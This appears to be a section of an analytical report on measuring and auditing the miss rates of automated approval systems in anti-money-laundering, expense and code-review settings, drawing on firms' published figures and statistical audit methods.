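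The penalty was therefore for a poorly supported threshold that managers kept after their own tests had discredited it, apparently because they lacked the capacity to review more cases. The number of misses mattered less. A spokesperson told AFP that the bank files hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports a year (*US fines Bank of America US$1.2b for anti-money laundering violations*, The Straits Times), so 8,900 missing reports would be a small share. However, *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the bank had known for years that it was failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity and did not correct the violation.

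Dividing the $1.2 billion by the 8,900 reports gives about $135,000 per report. That figure is not a good estimate of what a miss costs a bank, because the penalty also covered weak checks on foreign accounts, late reports and other failures. The penalty still suggests that a bank's exposure depends heavily on what it did with its test results.

Legal 500 concludes that a bank should have "an objective false-negative tolerance", which Bank of America lacked for most of the period. The bank described a loss of reports as "permissible", which shows how easily a tolerance can become an excuse for losing them. A defensible limit has to be based on the risk of the missed activity, and the bank then has to hire enough people to stay within it or restrict the business that produces the alerts.

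### Too many alerts

Supervisors also criticise the opposite error, though less severely. In 2005 FinCEN's director, William Fox, complained about "defensive filing", in which banks report activity that isn't suspicious to protect themselves from regulators. He worried that such reports would fill the authorities' database with material of little value. In 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies published answers to common questions, partly to reduce this work. The agencies clarified how to treat transactions near $10,000 and said that no rule requires a bank to document every decision not to report.

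The advice on documentation is in some tension with the OCC order from ten months earlier, which requires Bank of America to record the key facts behind every such decision. Other banks that read both may well keep documenting everything.

In a 2018 statement, US agencies said that if a bank tests an AI system that finds suspicious activity its existing methods missed, they will not automatically conclude that those methods were deficient. Without some such assurance, a bank would have a reason not to check activity below its alert thresholds.

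No regulator seems to have fined a bank just for raising too many false alerts. Regulators usually penalize banks later, when the alerts pile up and suspicious activity goes unreported for months. Banks therefore have a strong incentive to escalate doubtful cases, provided they can keep up with reviewing them.

The EU has gone further for instant payments in euros, where false sanctions alerts had blocked many legitimate transfers. Since January 2025, payment providers have had to check their own customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, and immediately after new sanctions take effect. They may no longer screen the payer and payee against those lists during each instant payment. This removes a large source of false positives, but each provider now depends on the other to screen its own customers properly.

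## What firms report about approval systems in use

Firms more readily publish how much reviewing their approval systems save than how many cases those systems wrongly approve. Four of the systems in the table handle financial cases. The fifth approves changes to the code behind the websites of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel publishes more about its errors than the other firms do.

| System | Who makes the final decision | Reported automation | Published error figures |
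|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, expenses | Software within limits set by the customer, otherwise a person | About 85% fewer manual reviews | "99%+ accuracy" |
| FIS, money-laundering alerts | An analyst, in every case | Gathers evidence and recommends an outcome | None found |
| Starling, money-laundering alerts | Software, with an undisclosed amount of human review | Investigates and decides within 17 seconds | None found |
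| Amazon, sanctions matches | Software, or a person if its confidence is low | Over 60% of volume | 96% accuracy, 96% precision, 100% recall |
| Vercel, code changes | Software if the risk is low, otherwise a person | 58% of changes | Catches 93% and 92% of changes in two risky categories |

None of the figures in the last column is a miss rate for a whole system.

### From recommendation to decision

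In May, FIS (2026) and the AI developer Anthropic announced an agent that FIS promised would cut money-laundering investigations from hours to minutes. The Paypers reports that the agent links each statement in its summary to a source record. The agent leaves every decision to an analyst, so it isn't an automated approval system in the sense used here.

Besides faster first reviews, Amalgamated Bank expects to spend about 98% less time on deeper investigations and over 80% less on writing suspicious activity reports. The bank projected these savings by comparing its current work with what it expects the agent to do, and didn't measure them in live use. The agent logs its recommendation alongside the analyst's decision, so a bank could count how often analysts overrule the agent. That count would reveal more about errors than the time saved.

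The payments company Stripe has a similar arrangement, in which people keep the final decision. Phillippi and Cui (2026), in *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance*, report that Stripe's agents reduced the time reviewers spend on a case by 26% and earned helpfulness ratings above 96%. Neither number is an error rate, and a reviewer can find a summary helpful without knowing that it leaves out a payment that matters to the decision.

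Starling, which the FCA fined in 2024 over its sanctions screening, may have gone further. According to The Paypers (2026), its agent takes an alert from the bank's monitoring software, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling hasn't disclosed how much people review these decisions, how many alerts the agent handles or how many of those alerts are false. If an analyst has to confirm each closure, the agent only makes a recommendation in that time, and the system resembles FIS's. Otherwise, the agent can close a suspicious alert without anyone reading it.

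Ramp lets customers make this choice for its expense agent. It suggests settings such as automatic approval below $1,000 or only for certain departments. Expenses that the agent marks "requires review" or "rejection recommended" can go to a person whatever the amount. The agent runs only on live expenses, so Ramp advises customers to keep sending them to reviewers while checking the agent's recommendations, much like the shadow mode described earlier. A new business that keeps the default workflows may already have automatic approval on, and could miss this step if it never looks at the settings.

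ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), a summary of a talk by Ramp, describes an expense-approval agent that at first only made suggestions. Customers later asked it to approve small expenses automatically, such as those under $20. Ramp's engineers reported that the agent fully handled more than 65% of Ramp's own approvals, while Ramp's launch announcement said that it escalates 10–15% of expenses. The two figures may come from different dates or count different things.

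Ramp also stresses that reviewers always have the final say. They can reverse an automatic approval, but only if they look at it.

### What 99% accuracy leaves open

If the expense company's system is 99% accurate, it makes 100 errors on 10,000 claims. Accuracy counts needless reviews and wrongful approvals equally, so the system could miss anywhere from none to half of the 200 claims that need review.

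Ramp's two headline figures are also hard to reconcile. Suppose the company used to review every claim and now reviews 85% fewer, or 1,500 a month. At most 200 of those need review, so at least 1,300 reviews are unnecessary, and accuracy over all claims can't exceed 87%. Accuracy could reach 99% only if at least 14% of claims needed review, rather than 2%.

Ramp's customers may have that many doubtful expenses, but it seems more likely that the 99% covers only the expenses the agent decided itself, not those it referred to people. In that case, if the system approves 8,500 claims and 1% of those approvals are wrong, it approves 85 claims that needed review, a miss rate of 43%. But "99%+" could also mean 99.9%, in which case the system would wrongly approve eight or nine claims, a miss rate of about 4%.

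The origin of the 99% figure is also unclear. Ramp's launch press release, reproduced in Finextra's *Ramp rolls out AI agents*, attributes it to early customers. If those customers compared the agent with their own reviewers, the figure measures how often the two agreed. Ramp's engineers found that finance teams often approve reasonable expenses that break the policy, and ZenML's summary adds that some reviewers made lazy decisions, particularly at weekends. Such a comparison would count the approval of an out-of-policy dinner as correct if the agent and a lenient reviewer both approved it.

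Ramp therefore built its own sets of expenses. Every week, staff from engineering, design and other teams labelled expenses together to settle the right answers. Ramp hasn't published the agent's results on these sets. Customers get a dashboard showing how often reviewers agree with the agent. This agreement rate has the same weakness as the customers' own comparisons and may give little information about approvals that no reviewer opens.

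Ramp also said in its launch announcement that the agent caught 15 times more out-of-policy spending than alternatives without AI. Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* later gave a figure of seven times. Even if seven times is right, the share the agent misses depends on how much a company caught before. A company that used to catch 10% of its out-of-policy spending would now catch 70%, but one that used to catch 2% would catch only 14%.

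### Amazon's 100% recall

Amazon screens about two billion transactions a day for sanctions and similar restrictions. It described its three-tier system in November 2025, according to AWS News Feed's *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening* (2025). The first tier compares names and addresses with sanctions lists and deliberately flags too many possible matches. The second uses conventional machine learning to discard weak matches. In the third, AI agents investigate the remaining matches. For example, one agent compares names, another compares addresses, and another combines the findings into a recommendation. If the agents' confidence is too low, the case goes to a human investigator.

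Amazon reports that the agents achieved 96% accuracy, 96% precision and 100% recall on "historical decisions". If a positive is a true sanctions match, the agents missed none, and Amazon comes closer than the other four firms to reporting zero false negatives. But Amazon doesn't disclose how many true matches the test contained. If there were only 20, catching all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of 14%.

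The three percentages are also an odd combination. When a system misses no positives, all its errors are false positives. Subtracting accuracy from 100% gives those errors as a share of all cases, and subtracting precision from 100% gives them as a share of the cases marked positive. The two shares can be equal only if the agents marked every case positive. Even allowing for rounding in all three figures, the agents can't have correctly marked more than about 30% of the test cases negative. That share should be far higher in an ordinary alert queue, where nearly every match is false.

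Amazon may have tested mostly true matches, or calculated the figures on different sets of cases. It may also have used "positive" to mean a harmless alert, the reversal of labels described at the start. Recall of 100% would then mean that the agents recognised every harmless alert, and precision of 96% would mean that one in 25 alerts they cleared was a true match. This reading is probably wrong, but the published figures don't rule it out.

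Amazon adds that the agents outperform human investigators. This comparison must use better answers than the investigators' own past decisions, because the investigators would score perfectly against their own decisions. Amazon doesn't explain how the better answers were established.

The result for the third tier also excludes true matches that the earlier tiers discarded. If the second tier wrongly drops 2% of true matches, the whole system misses at least 2%, however good the agents are. Early versions of the agents made a similar mistake by skipping the address check when two names looked different. Amazon now uses software to enforce the order of the main steps and requires all the findings before the final recommendation.

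Amazon's description of the human role is inconsistent too. It says it needs people only in "rare cases", but also that the system automates decisions for just over 60% of the volume. If people decide the rest, they handle just under 40%.

### How Vercel measured its catch rates

Until recently, an engineer had to approve every change to Vercel's largest code repository, which receives over 400 a week. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes the system that replaced this rule (a "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to the code). A language model reads each change and marks it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high risk and need a human reviewer. Software approves low-risk changes, such as new colours or corrected documentation. Under two fixed rules, a person must review any change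 that affects 100 or more files or certain protected files, even if the model marks it low risk.

Vercel prefers needless reviews to misses because a miss can release dangerous code, while a needless review takes a little time. The model marked 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. Since Vercel's policy requires human review of both, the model's miss rates were 7% and 8%. The fixed rules may have caught some of the changes the model missed. At the model's miss rates, the expense company would miss 14 to 16 claims a month.

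Although the model leans toward caution, it marks a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. It escalated only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes, so Vercel could probably lower the miss rate if it accepted more reviews.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled every change without affecting approvals, while staff compared its labels with their own risk assessments and spent about three weeks improving the prompt. In the second, engineers could see the labels and report mistakes. The software started approving changes only in the third phase. The 93% and 92% are the shares of changes in each category that the model marked high risk during this experiment.

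These are measured results, but Vercel doesn't give the number of changes in each category. A rate of 93% could mean 13 out of 14, which is compatible with a true miss rate of 30%, or 930 out of 1,000, which limits it to about 8.5%. Vercel also doesn't say who sorted the changes into categories. If the categories came from the model's own descriptions, a security change that the model mistook for a styling change wouldn't count as a missed security change.

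Vercel also found that engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review. This put an upper bound of 0.6% on the revert rate, against a limit of 1%. It doesn't bound the miss rate, because a security flaw that nobody has noticed doesn't lead to a revert.

The comparison group, 513 low-risk changes that people did review, is also weak. Engineers reverted two of them, and Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. But review was voluntary, and engineers could ask for it when they felt unsure about a change, so the changes that skipped review may have been safer to begin with.

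The only rollback linked to an incident supports the earlier point that reviewers also miss risks. The model had correctly marked the change high risk, but a person reviewed and approved it anyway. Reviews of high-risk changes may since have improved. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to about five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The smaller workload may have helped, as may the model's explanations of the risk, which reviewers could now see.

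### Five figures to ask for

None of these firms publishes a release criterion of zero false negatives along with its test size and escalation rate. A limited web search found no other firm that does, though banks may well have such criteria in internal documents.

Two of the firms describe small sets of cases that their software must get right. Vercel runs three tests of whether hidden instructions can trick the model, and requires a score of 100% on them before every release. Ramp began with five expenses that it could not allow its agent to get wrong, then added more. These are sensible checks for known dangers, but five cases without a miss would be compatible with a miss rate of 45%, even if the cases were a random sample.

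The most complete error counts come from Bretton AI, which sells compliance agents to banks. *Moving an agent to production* (Thompson, 2026) reports a test in which the company's agent looked up facts such as a person's country and date of birth. Across 2,803 items about people, the agent missed 44, or about 1.6%, and gave 94 wrong answers. It missed none of 259 items about companies. The upper bound on the miss rate for companies would be just over 1% if those items were independent, but they came from only 95 companies, and counting companies instead of items raises the bound to 3.1%.

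Bretton's test used synthetic records, and the agent looked up facts without approving anything, so the results include no escalation rate. They do show that a vendor can publish its misses and the size of its test without revealing customers' data.

To judge an approval system, a reader needs five figures or facts:

1. *The definition of a case needing review.* Vercel publishes a list of high-risk changes. Ramp's definition depends on each customer's policy, so its single accuracy figure covers many definitions.
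2. *The number of test cases that needed review.* Ramp, Amazon and Vercel all leave this out of their main accuracy or catch-rate figures.
3. *The number of those cases that the system approved.* A percentage is enough only if the reader also has the second figure.
4. *The automation rate on ordinary cases.* Ramp, Amazon and Vercel give some version of this.
5. *The results of audits after release.* These should include how many approved cases people reread, how they chose them and how many had needed review. None of the five firms publishes this, and Vercel's count of reverted changes is the nearest substitute.

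The expense company could report all five in a few lines. For example, it might state that its system approved none of 299 test claims that needed review under the written policy, and that the system approves 55% of claims in an ordinary month. It could add that reviewers reread 1,000 randomly chosen approvals from that month and found none that had needed review.

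## Checking approved cases after release

During the release test, the expense company had a label for every claim. After release, reviewers label only the claims the system escalates, and nobody reads the others unless something goes wrong.

### Why misses stay hidden

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. With automated approval, reviewers don't see the cases the system approves, so a dashboard built from their decisions could show hundreds of needless reviews and no wrongful approvals, however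 many the system had made.

Some labels arrive later by other routes. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay in a working card-fraud system. Investigators blocked 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders report some frauds weeks later, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements. Card disputes at least have a deadline, after which few new labels will arrive.

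Expense claims have no such deadline. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by a professional body for fraud examiners, covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own employers. The expense frauds lasted a median of 18 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all cases. Tips exposed 43% of all the frauds. The typical expense fraud cost $1,900 a month, which an employee could reach with ten claims of $190, each under the $200 cap in the limited release described earlier. These figures exclude undetected frauds.

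Waiting longer for labels doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late labels bias an estimate if the delay or the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or on the label itself. Otherwise, they only make the estimate out of date. The expense company's choice of labelled claims depends on both the model and the label, because reviewers see a claim only if the model escalated it, and people send tips only about claims that look wrong.

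Meanwhile, employees learn what the system approves. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes how fraudsters gradually adapt to a detector and late labels make the change harder to notice. Many firms therefore monitor incoming cases for unusual shifts in amounts, merchants or scores. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on about 590,000 online payments, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. It detected the artificial changes that altered the payments' recorded features but missed the one that altered only which payments were fraudulent.

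Private taxi rides would have the same effect on the expense company if employees began claiming them as business trips. The fares and merchants would look the same as before, and only the share of honest claims would change. The model's confidence is also unreliable here. Solozobov notes that performance estimates based on it typically become too optimistic when behaviour changes.

### What a random audit shows

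The company can get a fair sample by having people review approved claims chosen at random, so that every approved claim has the same chance of being checked regardless of how the system assessed it. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on investigating card fraud, random sampling also helps find new fraud patterns that existing models miss.

A random audit, however, is weak evidence of a low miss rate. Suppose the system approves 7,000 of the month's 10,000 claims, and reviewers reread 300 of them and find nothing wrong. By the zero-failure formula, up to about 1% of approvals could still be wrong, which is 70 claims, or 35% of the 200 that need review. In the release test, 300 cases without an error limited the miss rate to 1% because every case needed review. In the audit, nearly all of the 300 are harmless claims that the system was unlikely to get wrong.

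The next table shows how often such an audit would find anything.

| Misses in the month | Miss rate | Chance that 300 audits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% |
| 20 | 10% | 58% |
| 70 | 35% | 95% |

Finding no misses in a month is therefore the most likely result, even for a system that misses one bad claim in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the system had missed at most two claims that month, reviewers would have to reread about 4,400 of the 7,000 approvals and find no misses, which would undo most of the automation.

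Pooling the audits over a year makes the task more manageable. The company approves 84,000 claims a year, and a 1% miss rate allows 24 misses. About 9,500 audits, or 790 a month, would show that the company had stayed within that limit if none of them found a miss. At five minutes each, they would take 66 hours a month. But the result would still describe the past year, and the software, suppliers and employees may all have changed during that time.

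Counting the bad claims that reviewers catch takes less work than checking approved cases, and a drop in that count is a warning sign. If the system were approving 70 of the usual 200 bad claims, reviewers would find only 130 in their queue, and somebody should notice. But a new kind of bad claim that the system always approves would raise the total above 200 without reducing the number caught.

The limit rises if auditors overlook bad claims, as it does in banks' below-the-line tests. If they miss one in five, it rises here from 70 to 87. The company can estimate the share they miss by mixing some known bad claims into the audit sample.

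### Auditing more heavily near the threshold

Most misses probably have scores just below the threshold, so auditing more claims there should find more of them. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 approved claims fall in a band just below the threshold. The company audits 200 of those and 100 of the other 6,000.

| Score | Approved | Audited | Misses found | Claims that each audit stands for | Estimated misses |
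|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Lower | 6,000 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Weighting each miss by the number of claims it stands for, as with the extra foreign invoices in the release test, gives an estimate of 30 misses among all approvals. The unweighted rate, six misses in 300 audits or 2%, would give 140. In general, a missed claim that had probability π of an audit counts as 1/π. Each missed claim then counts once on average, because it enters the sample with probability π and counts 1/π when it does.

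Suppose there are 30 misses near the threshold and three below. A plain random sample of 300 would include 1.4 of them on average, while this one would include six. The typical error in the estimated total would also fall from about 27 claims to 17.

This plan is worse at ruling out misses, though. If all 100 audits in the lower band are clean, that band could still contain up to 177 misses, compared with 70 among all approvals after a clean plain sample. The invented invoice with a genuine order number probably has a low score, so the company most needs the audit in this band, to find misses that the score doesn't detect.

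*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows how large the bias can be without weights. In its example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equal the true outcomes, so the true average is 0.5. If auditors check everything above 0.5 and 1% of the rest, the unweighted average of the audited cases is about 0.75. The paper also requires every case to have some minimum chance of an audit, because weights can't correct for cases that had no chance of being picked.

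If the company cares more about money than about the number of misses, it can audit large claims more often. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating the share of a company's recorded money that is misstated. The method picks transactions according to their value and, if available, an AI system's suspicion score, then updates a confidence interval after each audit. The auditor can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, and the stated confidence still holds. If the AI scores are uninformative, a version of the method learns to ignore them.

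### When audits justify automation

Deng, whose tests on fraud data appeared earlier, uses random audits to decide whether a system may keep approving cases. The system approves transactions that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one and sends the rest to analysts. There are separate limits for approving frauds and blocking honest payments.

Analysts also audit a fixed share of all transactions at random, and each audit's label becomes available only after a delay. The system may approve transactions below a given threshold if

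upper bound on the error rate + *L* × average age of the evidence ≤ limit.

The upper bound comes from the audits whose labels have arrived. *L*, the allowance for change, is the most the organisation thinks the error rate could rise per day or other period. Transactions that fail the condition go to analysts. Using more months of audits lowers the first term but raises the second, because the evidence is older on average.

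A short proof explains why the allowance is needed. Suppose the expense company knows every score, every past audit and every label that has arrived so far, but has no labels yet for today's approvals. Deng describes two scenarios that fit everything the company knows. In one, every claim it approves today is harmless, and in the other, every one needed review. The system makes the same approvals in both, so its error rate today is 0% in the first and 100% in the second. The company therefore can't certify today's risk from past labels and current scores unless it also assumes something about how fast that risk can change.

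One of Deng's records, covering the first test day for online payments, shows how the rule works. The system had 6,643 audits below its chosen threshold, which were about 15 days old on average and included 85 errors. The upper bound was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so with *L* set to zero the system could approve payments. It approved 2,777 and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Forty-one of the approved payments (1.48%) were fraudulent.

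That left a margin of 0.094 percentage points. An allowance of 0.01 points a day would have totaled 0.15 points, more than the margin, so the system could not have approved payments at that threshold.

The main results assume no change in risk. The last column of the table shows the results when the risk was allowed to rise by 2.5% of its limit each period. A period was a day for online payments, an hour for cards and one of the dataset's time steps for bitcoin.

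| Data | Limit on errors among approvals | Cases automated | Cases that people read | Automated with a common 0.1% limit | Automated with an allowance for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Card transactions | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 67.4% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 3.4% | 59.5% |

The shares of cases automated and read by people add up to more than 100% because people audit some automated cases. Deng used audit rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for the three datasets and a three-period delay before labels arrived. For card transactions, the share automated ranged from about 33% to 96% depending on which transactions the simulation happened to audit. The workload also had peaks that the averages don't show. In at least 5% of observed hours, people had to read every card transaction.

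Auditing more cases can reduce the total number that people read. For online payments, people read 27.0% of cases in total when the audit rate was 5%, because the system had too little evidence to approve many. The total was lowest, 23.2%, at an audit rate of 10%, then rose to 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. (The main comparison gives 24.1% for the 10% policy, and Deng doesn't explain the difference.) When labels arrived without delay, the best audit rate for cards and bitcoin was 20%.

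Choosing *L* is the weak point. Deng tried to estimate it from each dataset's earlier periods, but the audits were too sparse to give a useful number. In a separate simulation, the system's current risk was slightly above its limit, so the rule should not have authorised automation. With the correct allowance, it still did so at most 4% of the time. With half the correct allowance, that rose to as much as 61%, and with none, to nearly 100%. Too large an allowance is safer but leaves little to automate.

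Deng's final test used BAF, a set of a million synthetic applications to open accounts. In a plan fixed before anyone inspected the individual records, Deng predicted that with an allowance of 10% of the limit per month, all ten runs would send every application to people. Instead, about 99% stayed automated, and all ten runs failed the preset criterion. The evidence was only a month old, so the allowance used up little of the limit. Even approving every application in the test period would have met the 2% limit, since only 1.3% were fraudulent. Deng concludes that organisations cannot all use the same allowance to decide when to stop automating.

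The study is retrospective and uses public datasets that contain no real audits or analysts' decisions, so Deng simulated the audits and assigned the delays. It therefore can't show whether analysts would keep up with the audits, label cases correctly or change their behaviour once the software approved most cases. Three of the datasets had also informed earlier stages of the research, the card data cover only two days, and the bitcoin results leave out every transaction without a known label. The study does give a company a way to work out whether its audits could ever support its limit.

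For the expense company, suppose the limit is 0.1% of approvals, or seven misses a month. If it audits 300 approvals a month for a year and finds no misses, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.083%. If labels take a month to settle, the evidence is 6.5 months old on average, so the error rate could rise by about 0.0026 percentage points a month without exceeding the limit. That is one extra monthly miss every five or six months. A limit of zero allows for neither uncertainty in the audit estimate nor a rise in the error rate, so under Deng's rule every claim would go to a person.

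### What to do about a discovered miss

Suppose an audit finds that the system approved an invoice from a supplier whose bank details had just changed. The company first contains the problem by stopping or recalling the payment, if it can, and escalating every further invoice with new bank details from any supplier, because the fault probably isn't specific to this one.

The next step is to search past approvals for similar cases. The search should go back at least to the release of the version that made the mistake, and further if earlier versions might share the fault. Separate searches for the same supplier, template and missing check will find different claims. People should read all the matches, because reading only a random sample could leave a wrongful payment in place.

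How the company found the miss affects what it can infer. If it audits 300 of 7,000 approvals at random, one miss represents about 23 in that month, and the upper bound on misses rises from 70 to about 110. The company can't apply this weighting to a miss it learned about from a tip, because nobody knows how likely such a miss was to produce a tip. Expense frauds also last a median of 18 months, so a miss reported today may come from a version of the system that the company has already replaced.

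The company should decide before release which findings will narrow or suspend automation. After a miss, the people who depend on the automation rate will have reasons to call it an exception, much as Bank of America's managers had a test repeated when they disliked its result. The rule could look like this:

| Finding | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Minor miss | Correct it and count it toward the limit | None |
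| Serious miss with a known cause | Escalate the whole affected category | Search finished, corrected version passes a new test |
| Serious miss with an unknown cause | Suspend all automatic approval | Company can say which cases are affected |
| Approval that a fixed rule should have blocked | Suspend all automatic approval | Engineers have checked every route to approval |
| Audits no longer support the limit | Lower the threshold or automate fewer categories | New audits support the limit again |

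The last row also applies when nobody has found a miss but the audits have become too old or too few.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, go further and let a formula do the narrowing. Their system gives each decision a confidence score. An expert checks every decision below a cut-off and spot-checks the others with a small probability γ. If α is the share of errors that may escape and η sets how strongly the rule reacts, then

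- each error found in a spot check raises the cut-off by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, and
- each error found below the cut-off lowers it by ηα.

With 5% spot checks and a limit of 1%, one miss found in a spot check raises the cut-off as much as 1,880 caught errors lower it. The expense company would need more than nine months to catch that many errors. The effect is this large because each miss found by a 5% spot check stands for 20 misses, and a 1% limit allows 20 misses in 2,000 bad claims. If η is 0.1, a single miss found this way sends every claim to reviewers for months.

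Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape stays close to α over time, without assuming anything about how the cases change. This doesn't contradict Deng's proof, because the result covers the average over the whole period and doesn't guarantee anything about today's approvals. The bound is loose when errors are rare. With η at 0.1 and 2,400 bad claims a year, the expected share could be up to 1.25 percentage points above α after the first year. The proof also assumes that experts never make mistakes. In the researchers' tests on two sets of possibly unsafe chatbot answers, three versions of the method all came close to the target on one set, and two of them slightly exceeded it on the other.

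### Should one miss stop the system?

A company that has promised zero false negatives may feel it should stop using the system after the first miss, because the system has failed to do what it was released to do. A rule of stopping at once is also simple and hard to evade. Misses tend to share causes, so finding one may mean there are many more.

The release test did not establish that the system would never miss a claim that needs review. A system that misses 0.1% of these claims will miss an average of 2.4 a year at this company and has a 91% chance of missing at least one, so a rule that suspends it after any miss would probably suspend it within a year even if it performs as expected.

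The rule would also discourage auditing. If reviewers audit 300 approvals a month, their chance of finding one of that system's misses within a year is about 10%. If they audit 3,000, it is 64%. The system would be six times as likely to be suspended with the larger audit, so managers who wanted to keep it running would have a reason to audit less.

Suspending the system also does little to prevent scattered misses. If reviewers overlook 5% of bad claims, the company misses ten bad claims a month when they review every claim and 10.2 when the system approves most claims first. A month of suspension would therefore add 7,000 reviews and prevent an average of 0.2 misses, provided the reviewers stayed as careful with the longer queue.

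The calculation changes when misses have a common cause, especially one that somebody is exploiting, because every day of continued automation then adds to the loss. After the first serious miss, the company should therefore stop automatic approval for its category, at least until the search is finished. Stopping the whole system makes sense if the company can't tell how far the fault extends, or if the miss got past a fixed rule, since a single case disproves the company's claim that such an approval was impossible.
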